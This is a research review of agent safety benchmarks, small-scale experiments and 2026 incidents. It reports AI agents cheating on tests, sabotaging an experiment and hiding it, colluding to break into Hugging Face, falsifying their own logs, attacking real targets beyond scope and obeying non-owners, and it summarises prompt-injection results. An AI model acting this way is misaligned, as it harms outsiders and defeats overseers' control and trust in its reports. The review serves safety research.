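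A benchmark that doesn't state its rules may test whether an agent can guess what the benchmark's designers wanted. In MobileSafetyBench, an agent must ask permission every time before it shares private information, while in another benchmark it must judge whether sharing suits the social situation, so the same behaviour is marked right in one and wrong in the other. In a test of customer-management software, Hong and colleagues found two almost identical questions about whether a sales lead was qualified. The agent was supposed to answer one and refuse the other as a breach of privacy.

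They contrast this with a rule for an airline assistant, which mustn't cancel a booking if the passenger has already flown part of it. A program can check that rule from the booking and the agent's actions, and can also enforce it. Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements from three sets of rules and judged that ordinary software could enforce 93 of them, usually by checking a tool call before carrying it out. But the cancellation tool in the airline benchmark makes no such check and leaves the decision to the model. A failure there shows that the model broke a rule, but a real airline's software might have blocked the cancellation.

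The 9% figure reflects worse on tests for commercial products than on research into catastrophic risk. All five benchmarks with general checkable rules concerned agents with a narrow job, where a company can list what it forbids. Nobody can write such a list for an agent with a command line and a month to work. A prompt injection test may not need one, because an agent that sends salary data to a stranger has plainly acted against its user. And researchers who want to know whether an agent will take a harmful shortcut that nobody has forbidden can't include a rule against it.

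### Safety scores and general capability

Safety benchmarks might agree with one another because they all reward general capability, so agreement wouldn't prove that they measure safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues raised this worry in *Safetywashing* (2024). They reduced each language model's results on ordinary capability tests to a single number, then compared that number with the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with capability. A developer could therefore raise its safety scores by training a more capable model and present this as progress in safety research.

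Agents' safety scores can also improve simply because the underlying model is more capable. When Hong and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in customer-service tests from the same family as the airline benchmark, the share of runs that broke a rule fell from 52% to 20%. Customers would benefit from that improvement, but it doesn't show that anyone has found a better safety method. In the public injection competition, the more capable Claude models were also harder to attack. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5.

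The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Attackers in the same competition elicited all 37 harmful behaviours from Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's strongest models in 2025. Li and colleagues also list several agent benchmarks on which more capable models did worse, including one where larger models were often easier for a compromised agent to manipulate. Agent safety scores can rise or fall as capability increases, depending on the test. Li and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same level of usefulness, which would help separate safety from capability. Researchers could also test a safety method by applying it to one model and leaving everything else unchanged.

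### Asking a model what it would do

Despite these faults, agent tests have an important advantage over questionnaires, which describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that questionnaires lack construct validity because the method relies on a model being able to predict its own conduct and reporting it accurately. An agent also has different options from a model answering a question, and its actions change the situation it faces next.

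SafePro, a benchmark of professional work in Li and colleagues' catalogue, provides some evidence for this. Most of the models tested behaved unsafely in about half of the tasks or more, even though they could recognise what was unsafe. Anthropic found a related gap in Claude Opus 4.6 after giving an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, access to internal reports on the new model and asking for an assessment. Opus 4.5's assessment was that Opus 4.6 had learned to refuse harmful requests in conversation but hadn't fully carried this over to using tools. Anthropic considered this largely fair, although it doesn't trust Claude as an independent authority on such questions.

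This is a good reason for academics to build agents, even small ones. The email study records whether the assistant sends the file, which no questionnaire can do. But part of the argument also applies to small agent tests, because a mailbox of twenty tidy messages differs from a real one in what the agent reads and in the consequences of its actions.

### Which faults money could fix

A larger budget would help most with realism. It could pay for working copies of banks and offices, tasks that last for weeks, and skilled attackers who keep trying after the standard attacks fail. It could also pay for enough variations on each scenario to show whether a result depends on a single tool or sentence. Limited realism and too few variations are the faults most closely tied to the small scale of academic work.

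Other faults come from how researchers define and report safety, so unlimited computing power would not fix them. Measuring usefulness is cheap. Running each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks once without an attack would cost about $49 with Claude Fable 5.2, based on the earlier estimate of $317 for the 629 attack cases. Writing down the rules and weighting harms by severity mainly take thought. Checking for an inverted score would take almost no computing power, because a scripted agent that obeys every injection should have an attack success rate of 100%.

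Wealthy developers have these problems too. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI reports prompt injection as a robustness score, where higher is better, while Anthropic reports attack success, where lower is better. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. Readers can't tell from the two companies' reports whose agent is safer.

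Checking benchmarks against real incidents depends more on access to records than on computing power. Researchers would need records of what deployed agents did, including the many times nothing went wrong, and companies hold most of these.

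## Experiments on whether small-agent findings hold for stronger models

Even a benchmark without these faults measures only the models that researchers run on it. Critics of small-agent research assume that its findings won't transfer to more capable systems. Researchers can check this by giving the same test to weaker and stronger models. As capability increases, a failure may grow, shrink, or appear suddenly past a threshold. Language model agents show some failures that grow and others that shrink, but the best evidence for thresholds comes from much simpler agents.

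A single run can show that a failure is possible, and comparing several models can show whether it grows or shrinks as models become more capable. Predicting how often a future system will fail also requires test conditions that match its real use, which no sandbox can guarantee.

### Flawed rewards and sudden shifts

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards, each close but not identical to what a designer would want. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000 and scored every agent on both the flawed reward and the true one.

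With five of the nine proxy rewards, larger agents did worse on the true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. One sudden drop came in a simulation of a car joining a motorway. The true aim was short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks let the car merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there.

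Stopping one car can raise the average speed. Suppose that 20 cars would all travel at 20 metres per second after a merge. If one car stops instead and the other 19 speed up to 25, the average rises to 23.75, even though the stopped car never reaches its destination.

A researcher who tested only the small networks would have thought this reward was harmless. Critics distrust cheap experiments of this kind, but the result directly supports their view of transfer.

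However, four of the nine rewards caused no such drop. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger agents flew better and scored more points. One of the failures is also debatable. In the COVID-19 simulation, a larger agent imposed restrictions earlier, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It did badly on the true reward only because that reward included the political damage from acting before the public could see a reason to.

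### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

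Other games gave similar results. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze went to a yellow gem 89% of the time when the alternative was a red line. Another agent earned its reward by opening chests and had trained in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

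Langosco and colleagues varied the training levels rather than the agent's capability, and found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. These experiments show that the failure exists and that one cause is training that doesn't distinguish the intended goal from an easier one, but they don't show how the failure changes with capability. Langosco and colleagues argue that it becomes more dangerous in capable agents, because a skilled agent with a wrong goal can do more damage than a clumsy one, but they didn't test this.

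Reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how work is scored, has since appeared in frontier models. Anthropic found that models which learned to do this in its own training environments became misaligned more broadly. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute follow up this finding outside a company's production training. They released their code and some of the models.

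The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports another case, in which agents had to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproved statement became trivially true, and the automatic checker did not detect the problem.

The CoinRun failure is harder to look for in a frontier model. Langosco and colleagues designed the training levels, so they knew which two goals the agent could not tell apart. Outsiders know too little about a company's training data to identify such goals.

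Sudden shifts are also hard to detect in language model agents, because studies usually compare two or three models from a family, which is too few to distinguish a jump from a steady rise. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, could train a series of networks that differed only in size.

### Attacks that agents start but can't finish

Some apparent thresholds may have a simple explanation. Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *WASP*, tested web agents on copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. The attacker could only write ordinary posts and comments, and tried to make the agent do things like delete the user's project. The researchers recorded whether the agent began to follow the attacker and whether the attacker's goal was actually met:

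| Model | Agent starts to follow the attacker | Attacker's goal met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 51.2% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.0% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.3% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.6% | 1.2% |
| o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% |

Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". The percentages are consistent with 84 attempts per model, so each figure in the last column, except o1's, represents only one to three successes, and the two Claude models are effectively tied.

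The jump to o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, is large, but not all the comparisons are fair. GPT-4o ran in a scaffold without a memory, which required a different form of attack. GPT-4o mini is a better comparison because, like o1, it ran in a simple tool-calling loop. Both measures rose sharply from GPT-4o mini to o1.

A steady improvement in skill can look like a sudden new danger if researchers count only finished attacks. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and the agent has the same independent chance of completing each one. At 70% per step, it finishes 3% of attacks. At 90% it finishes 35%, and at 97% it finishes 74%. Researchers who also recorded the first step would have seen the problem in the weakest agent, which completes that step 70% of the time.

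The same gap between starting and finishing appears when nobody is attacking. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, built BLIND-ACT, a benchmark of 90 tasks on a simulated desktop computer. In each task, an agent that presses on without thinking will do something harmful, unjustified or impossible. One user asks it to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them. Another asks it to run a script that tidies a folder, but there are two scripts and one deletes everything. A language model judged whether each of nine agents set out to do the undesirable thing and whether it succeeded. Results for six of them follow, with the last column calculated from the other two:

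| Model | Sets out to do it | Completes it | Share of starts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 21.1% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 54.1% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 35.5% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% | 61% |

The two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, attempted the wrong thing about as often as GPT-5, though they look safest if we count only completed actions. Claude Opus 4 attempted it less often than Llama but completed three times as large a share of its attempts, so it did the wrong thing more than twice as often. A stronger model does less harm only if it attempts harmful actions rarely enough to outweigh its greater ability to complete them.

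This is useful for a university group that can afford only a small model. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen's rate of attempts was a good estimate of the rates for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, though too high for Claude, but its rate of completed failures was a poor estimate for all of them.

Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably led models to set out to do the wrong thing, so the 80.8% average for this failure does not show how often it happens in ordinary use. The model that judged the transcripts, o4-mini, was also one of the nine models tested. Its judgments agreed closely with those of human readers, but the humans checked only transcripts from GPT-4.1.

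### Newer models from the same developers

Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences between them, though newer models usually differ in training as well as capability. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, tested teams of agents that planned trips, managed a user's affairs, wrote software or financial articles, or debated a question. In their benchmark, BAD-ACTS, one corrupted agent tries to persuade another agent on its team to take each of a core set of 238 harmful actions.

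The attacks worked 68% of the time with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 82% with the 70-billion-parameter one. The rate was 62% with GPT-4o mini and 76% with GPT-4.1. But the corrupted agent ran on the same model as the other agents, so switching to a stronger model also made the attacker stronger.

Two other attacks in the study avoid this problem because they use fixed text. When Nöther and colleagues added a hostile instruction to the user's request, it worked 52% of the time with the smaller Llama model and 64% with the larger one. When they put it in a tool's output, the test closest to indirect prompt injection, it worked 27.5% of the time with the smaller model and 30.9% with the larger one. The larger model was still more vulnerable in both tests, but only slightly in the second.

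The Qwen models showed the opposite trend. The corrupted agent succeeded 71% of the time with Qwen2.5 and 40% with Qwen3, a newer reasoning model, and both fixed-text attacks were also less effective against Qwen3. But Qwen3 was the most vulnerable of the eight models in travel planning, where the corrupted agent succeeded 95% of the time. These results don't support a general rule that capability makes agents easier or harder to corrupt.

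In OpenAgentSafety, the direction depends on how researchers measure harm. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave seven models 356 tasks with real software and simulated colleagues, some of whom had harmful aims. GPT-4.1 read each transcript and judged whether the agent had tried to do something unsafe. Separately, fixed rules checked whether the damage had actually happened, such as the loss of a protected file. Both percentages cover only the runs in which the agent got far enough to meet the danger:

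| Model | Runs that never met the danger | Unsafe according to the judge | Unsafe according to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 65.8% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5 | 34.8% | 52.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.3% | 51.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 49.1% | 49.1% |

GPT-5 is safer than GPT-4o according to the judge but more dangerous according to the rules. It also got into trouble more often, so the share of all runs that ended in actual damage rose from about 18% with GPT-4o to 34% with GPT-5.

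One explanation is the pattern from BLIND-ACT, in which the newer model tries fewer unsafe things but completes more of them. Another is that the judge misses more of what the newer model does. The share of tasks that the judge called safe but the rules flagged rose from 5.7% with GPT-4o to 13.8% with GPT-5, and many of these disagreements involved passwords and other security details. A study that uses an older model to judge a newer one could therefore report an improvement that didn't happen.

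More recent models don't show a consistent trend either. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed an agent in a fictional AI company that was about to remove a model's ability to report on itself. The agent had objected, the project lead had overruled it, and the experiment was due to run that night. They ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and counted how often the agent interfered without permission.

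Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 interfered in 8, 13, 2 and 5 of 20 runs, respectively. Only the fall from 13 to 2 is larger than chance would often produce in samples of this size. GPT-5.4 interfered in 5 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7. These models told the team what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11, once by replacing the experiment's data with zeros and reporting a normal run.

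Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates. They developed the scenario mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a different version might have elicited sabotage from the others. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini's output also mentioned that it might be in a test, which was more often than for any other model. The study is good evidence that covert sabotage exists in one frontier model, but it tells us little about which models are safest.

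Developers also respond to published failures. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the blackmail scenarios it published in 2025. A failure rate may therefore fall because developers worked on that problem, not because more capable models are safer in general. Such work could also explain why GPT-5 broke far fewer rules than GPT-4o in Hong and colleagues' customer-service tests.

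### One faulty test and 20,000 agents

A small set-up with a recent model can reveal failures that tests of single agents miss. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments by a single researcher at Harvard Business School. They involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent again for every round in which it worked.

Each agent had five tools and up to 20 tool calls to solve a programming problem. One of the problem's tests contained a mistake that would make correct code fail. The instructions forbade any trick to pass that test and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task.

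Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier code, in which code that passed the tests was marked as accepted. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats only partly stopped other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Warnings worked better if they came early. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not yet labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it already had.

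Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation than agents that hadn't (70% against 32%). The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

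Vaid tested six commercial models, but the first 14 experiments, with about 80% of the agents, used only Luna. Seeing an accepted cheat also increased cheating in every other OpenAI model tested and in two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This suggests that training matters more than size, since models of very different strength cheated more after seeing a cheat and at least one strong model did not. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the difference between developers may depend on the test.

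Vaid also measured activity inside the small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, which wasn't possible with the API models. The scale ran from 0, for an agent working alone, to 1, for an agent with explicit permission to cheat. Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. This fits the idea that acceptance acts as permission, but the confidence intervals overlap.

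Some evidence suggests that cheating spreads in the same way outside Vaid's set-up. The Next Web reports that the platform for DeepMind's mathematical agents automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, according to Redwood Research, one agent cited its peers' behaviour in its written reasoning as grounds for continuing. In this case, at least, a few tools and a short programming task were enough to reproduce a failure that also happens in larger systems.

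### Failure rates that depend on the set-up

Vaid's results also show that a failure rate from one test is a poor predictor of the rate in another. With no teammate's cheat to copy, Luna cheated 7% of the time alone, 33% in the first round of one team experiment, and never among 155 agents in teams of seven. Much of the variation came from one sentence, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Thirty of the 68 lone agents that received it cheated, compared with four of 68 agents in teams that didn't receive it. The scheming rate that fell sharply when researchers removed a single tool was just as sensitive to the set-up.

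The WASP figures depend on whether the user's request requires the agent to read the text containing the attack. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that in one of the original tasks, the agent has to post a fixed comment on a GitLab issue, which it can do without reading the description where the attack is hidden. An agent could therefore seem to resist an instruction it never read. In the harder version, the agent has to read the description to decide which of two comments to post. This version also replaces the default title of the attacker's post, "A note from a gentleman thief".

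The scaffold can matter more than the model. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) added a security system called Prudentia to WASP's tool-calling agent. No attack succeeded against any of the models tested, even when every diversion from the user's task counted as a success. A defence like this may transfer to stronger models better than a low attack rate does, because it doesn't depend on how one model behaves. An attacker who knows how the defence works would be a harder test.

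Researchers can get more from small tests by measuring what changes an agent's behaviour instead of reporting a single rate. *Propensity Inference*, by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, develops a statistical method for this and applies it to 12 features of an agent's environment. *SchemeArena* (2026) separates propensity from capability by testing whether agents scheme of their own accord and whether they can succeed at it when given guidance.

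The effect of a change in the set-up may also transfer better than the rate itself. In one of Vaid's experiments, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 9%, 17% and 44% of the time when the record contained no accepted cheat. After a single accepted cheat, the rates were 86%, 58% and 96%. Nobody could have predicted Luna's 44% from GPT-4.1's 9%, but the prediction that an accepted cheat would greatly increase cheating would have been right for all three models, though wrong for Claude Opus 5.5.

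## Observation of deployed agents and of real incidents

Vaid's agents, like nearly all the agents in the other experiments, worked on a problem that a researcher had written in advance. Researchers can also leave agents running among people and record what goes wrong, or investigate accidents afterwards. They did both in 2026, and some of the accidents involved frontier models attacking real organisations. This kind of evidence can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but it is a poor guide to how common they are.

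### Two weeks with six agents

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave 20 AI researchers two weeks to break six agents. The group, based mainly at Northeastern University, published its results in February, five months before the most serious incidents.

The agents ran on OpenClaw, a free scaffold that connects a model to chat, a memory and a command line. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer, an email account and access to a Discord chat server. The researchers put no restrictions on the agents' tools and let them edit their own instructions. Every agent had an owner, the person entitled to give it orders, but other people could also write to it. Of the four senses of "small", only low stakes applied, since the models were strong, their permissions were wide and the task was open-ended.

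In one case, a researcher gave a made-up password to Ash, an agent owned by someone else, and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash later revealed that a secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email containing the password. It had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, Ash offered to wipe its entire local email set-up, asked her to confirm, and then wiped it. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message on the email provider's website and had to reinstall the mail software.

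In the other case, an agent called Jarvis managed the mailbox of an invented owner. An email about returning some shoes contained the owner's Social Security number, bank account and medical details. A researcher posing as a colleague with a deadline asked for the number, and Jarvis refused. But when the researcher asked for a list of recent emails and then for their text, Jarvis gave him everything, including the number. A benchmark that tested only the direct request would have rated Jarvis as safe.

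Both of these agents ran on Kimi K2.5, but the two Claude agents also carried out most of the commands from someone who wasn't their owner. In a similar test, Ash gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails and the text of nine of them.

The agents rarely acted on their own initiative. People started most of the agents' actions, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and even an agent with instructions to act independently kept asking for directions. The study therefore provides more evidence about agents obeying the wrong person than about agents pursuing a goal too far.

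Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases and count at least ten significant security breaches, but they don't say how many attempts the 20 researchers made. They explain that they weren't trying to estimate failure rates, because a single counterexample is enough to prove that a system is vulnerable. They also describe five cases in which the agents held firm, for example by refusing to help fake the sender of an email. Eleven failures in 16 cases don't imply a 69% failure rate, because the researchers chose which cases to write up.

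### Thirty products with few published safety results

Outsiders know much less about the agents that people use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), published in February, documents 30 widely used agent products. Developers had disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of them, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23.

A developer may run tests without publishing them, so these figures measure disclosure, not safety. A year earlier, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had already found in *The AI Agent Index* that developers shared plenty of information about what their agents could do but little about how they managed risks. The second index changed its criteria for including products, so comparing the two can't show whether disclosure is improving.

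With so little published about ordinary use, the most detailed accounts of agents doing real damage come from tests that went wrong.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark's developers estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs because the specified flaw can't be exploited that way.

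METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work alone. Some of them, mostly those with impossible tasks, discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

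The attack grew out of an attempt to cheat on the benchmark. Within hours, the agents could generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had found its flag the wrong way. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had.

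The agents were well organised. One of them sent out hundreds of assignments, and in a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had at some point received work that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own chances, because the results would help the others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Many acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Agents also developed ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and at least 7% of the transcripts contained small tests of these methods.

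Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. They could not read most of this themselves, so they used about $400,000 worth of free API credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol do it. That model made errors, and it ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR says it can't rule out that the model misled the investigators. The other 95% or so ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that METR could not access.

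OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. Even so, METR's account of what happened is well supported, because the messages and transcripts can be checked against each other. Its explanation of why the agents acted as they did is less certain. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they accepted one another's assignments, but METR could not investigate this.

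### A hacking test with internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found its own incident on 28 July, when a security alarm detected unusual traffic leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes a test in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access and, as is usual in such tests, had switched off the filters that stop models from helping with hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations:

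| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the agents' actions had caused harm, but it says that in several cases the agents failed only because people were vigilant.

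These figures do have a denominator. The rate for Mythos 5 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%. That interval assumes the runs were independent, but they weren't, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. That doesn't explain every case, since agents also misbehaved in some runs with adequate instructions.

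The model may have treated the maintainer as a character in an exercise. AISI examined its reasons in a follow-up published on 23 October. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the institute restarted the model with a summary of its work so far, edited to say that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The model attacked just as often. When the researchers asked whether going ahead would be harmful, it often agreed that it would. It also sometimes justified an attack by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated, but it never wrongly concluded that a target was real.

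Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% is much higher than the 21% because it covers only runs that had already reached that point. Replays like these turn a single case into an experiment, since investigators can change one fact and see whether the behaviour changes. But investigators need access to the model to run them, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to selected organisations.

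### Mistakes on ordinary websites

Anthropic reported some milder cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data that was behind a fee or an access code, and getting round limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers the real-world effects minimal.

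Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in or sharing personal information, but did not mention submitting forms. In another case, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to persistence, meaning the model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

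The false tip required only a cheap model, a real form and an instruction with a gap in it, not a frontier model. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic did not discover it for more than two months. A less visible mistake might have gone unnoticed for longer.

### Which failures researchers had already described

Academic studies had described several of these failures before July 2026, though always on a smaller scale:

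| What happened in 2026 | Earlier academic work | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Agents worked around rules to pass or finish a task | Pan and colleagues (2022): agents exploited flawed rewards in simulations | Damage to outsiders' systems |
| Misconduct spread between agents | Nöther and colleagues (2025): a corrupted agent persuaded others to do harm. Shapira and colleagues (February 2026): unsafe practices spread between agents | Hundreds of agents, with no attacker to start it |
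| Agents acted for someone with no authority over them | Debenedetti and colleagues (2024): agents followed injected instructions. Shapira and colleagues (February 2026): agents obeyed non-owners | Other agents gave the orders |
| Hundreds of agents divided up a project | Hammond and colleagues (2025): an argument that agents might collude | That it happened at all |
| Agents devised their own attacks on live systems | None of the academic agent studies covered so far | Nobody had asked for the attacks |

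The match is closest for working around rules. AI safety researchers had worried about this for years, and the ExploitGym agents' cheating resembles the way Pan's agents stopped a car on the slip road. Vaid's experiments on the spread of cheating may help to explain the break-in, but they appeared in November, too late to anticipate it.

Coordination is a less clear case. METR thinks the agents on the message board reached milestones that even very long-running agents would probably not have reached alone. Hammond and colleagues had predicted that groups could have such abilities, but they based that prediction on an argument. None of the earlier experiments had shown hundreds of agents organising themselves, and a study with six agents could not have shown this.

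The attacks were not a complete surprise, because evaluators had been tracking models' hacking skills for years, and ExploitGym exists to measure them. AISI reported that a model had completed an expert-level hacking task for the first time (Computer Weekly, *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, December 2025). The new element was that agents used these skills on real targets without being asked to. A test of capability alone would not have revealed this behaviour, and an email assistant with three tools had no opportunity for it.

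### The danger of hindsight

The earlier studies can easily be made to look more prophetic than they were. The description "working around a restriction" is broad enough to fit almost any incident. Researchers had also published dozens of benchmarks covering many kinds of failure, so some were bound to resemble later incidents. To judge academic foresight fairly, we would also have to count the warnings that were not borne out, and no one has done so.

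Specialists with far better access than universities didn't foresee these events either. The same AISI report from December 2025 found early signs of capabilities related to autonomy, but only under tightly controlled conditions, and no harmful or spontaneous behaviour in any model it had tested. On 1 April 2026, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) reported in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that they had found no confirmed case of sabotage when they tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. Neither result was wrong, since the models were older and the tests were for other things, but someone who read both in the spring of 2026 would have had little reason to expect what happened in July.

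*Agents of Chaos*, the February study, found weaknesses that mattered later, such as deference to the wrong person, but its evidence about initiative did not carry over to the July attack. Its agents kept asking people what to do next, so a reader in March might reasonably have thought that agents were too passive to organise a campaign. A different model was behind most of the July attack. OpenAI described that model as highly persistent, and it had an impossible task and days to work on it.

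### How often, and how much worse

Cases are good evidence that a failure can happen, and detailed records can show how. Anthropic says the purpose of its own case studies is to give researchers concrete examples, such as an agent altering records, so that they can build tests for similar behaviour. Such tests would also be a way to begin checking benchmarks against real incidents, which nobody has done for the 40 in Li and colleagues' catalogue. For example, a university group could recreate the main features of the ExploitGym incident in a closed environment, with impossible tasks and a shared place to leave notes, and compare how several models behave.

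Frequency is much harder to estimate. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. After a fourth incident came to light, the company searched 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious as the four.

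That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts, or one per 2.3 million of those that Claude reviewed. In AISI's test, about one run in 12 went wrong. That rate is roughly ten million times the first, mainly because most of Anthropic's transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. A useful rate would count only runs in which an agent had the means and some reason to do harm, and nobody has that number for agents in ordinary use.

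It is also unclear what counts as one incident. One of Anthropic's four incidents covers four separate runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's website. The Hugging Face break-in involved about 700 agents, but they influenced one another, so statistically it is closer to one event than to 700.

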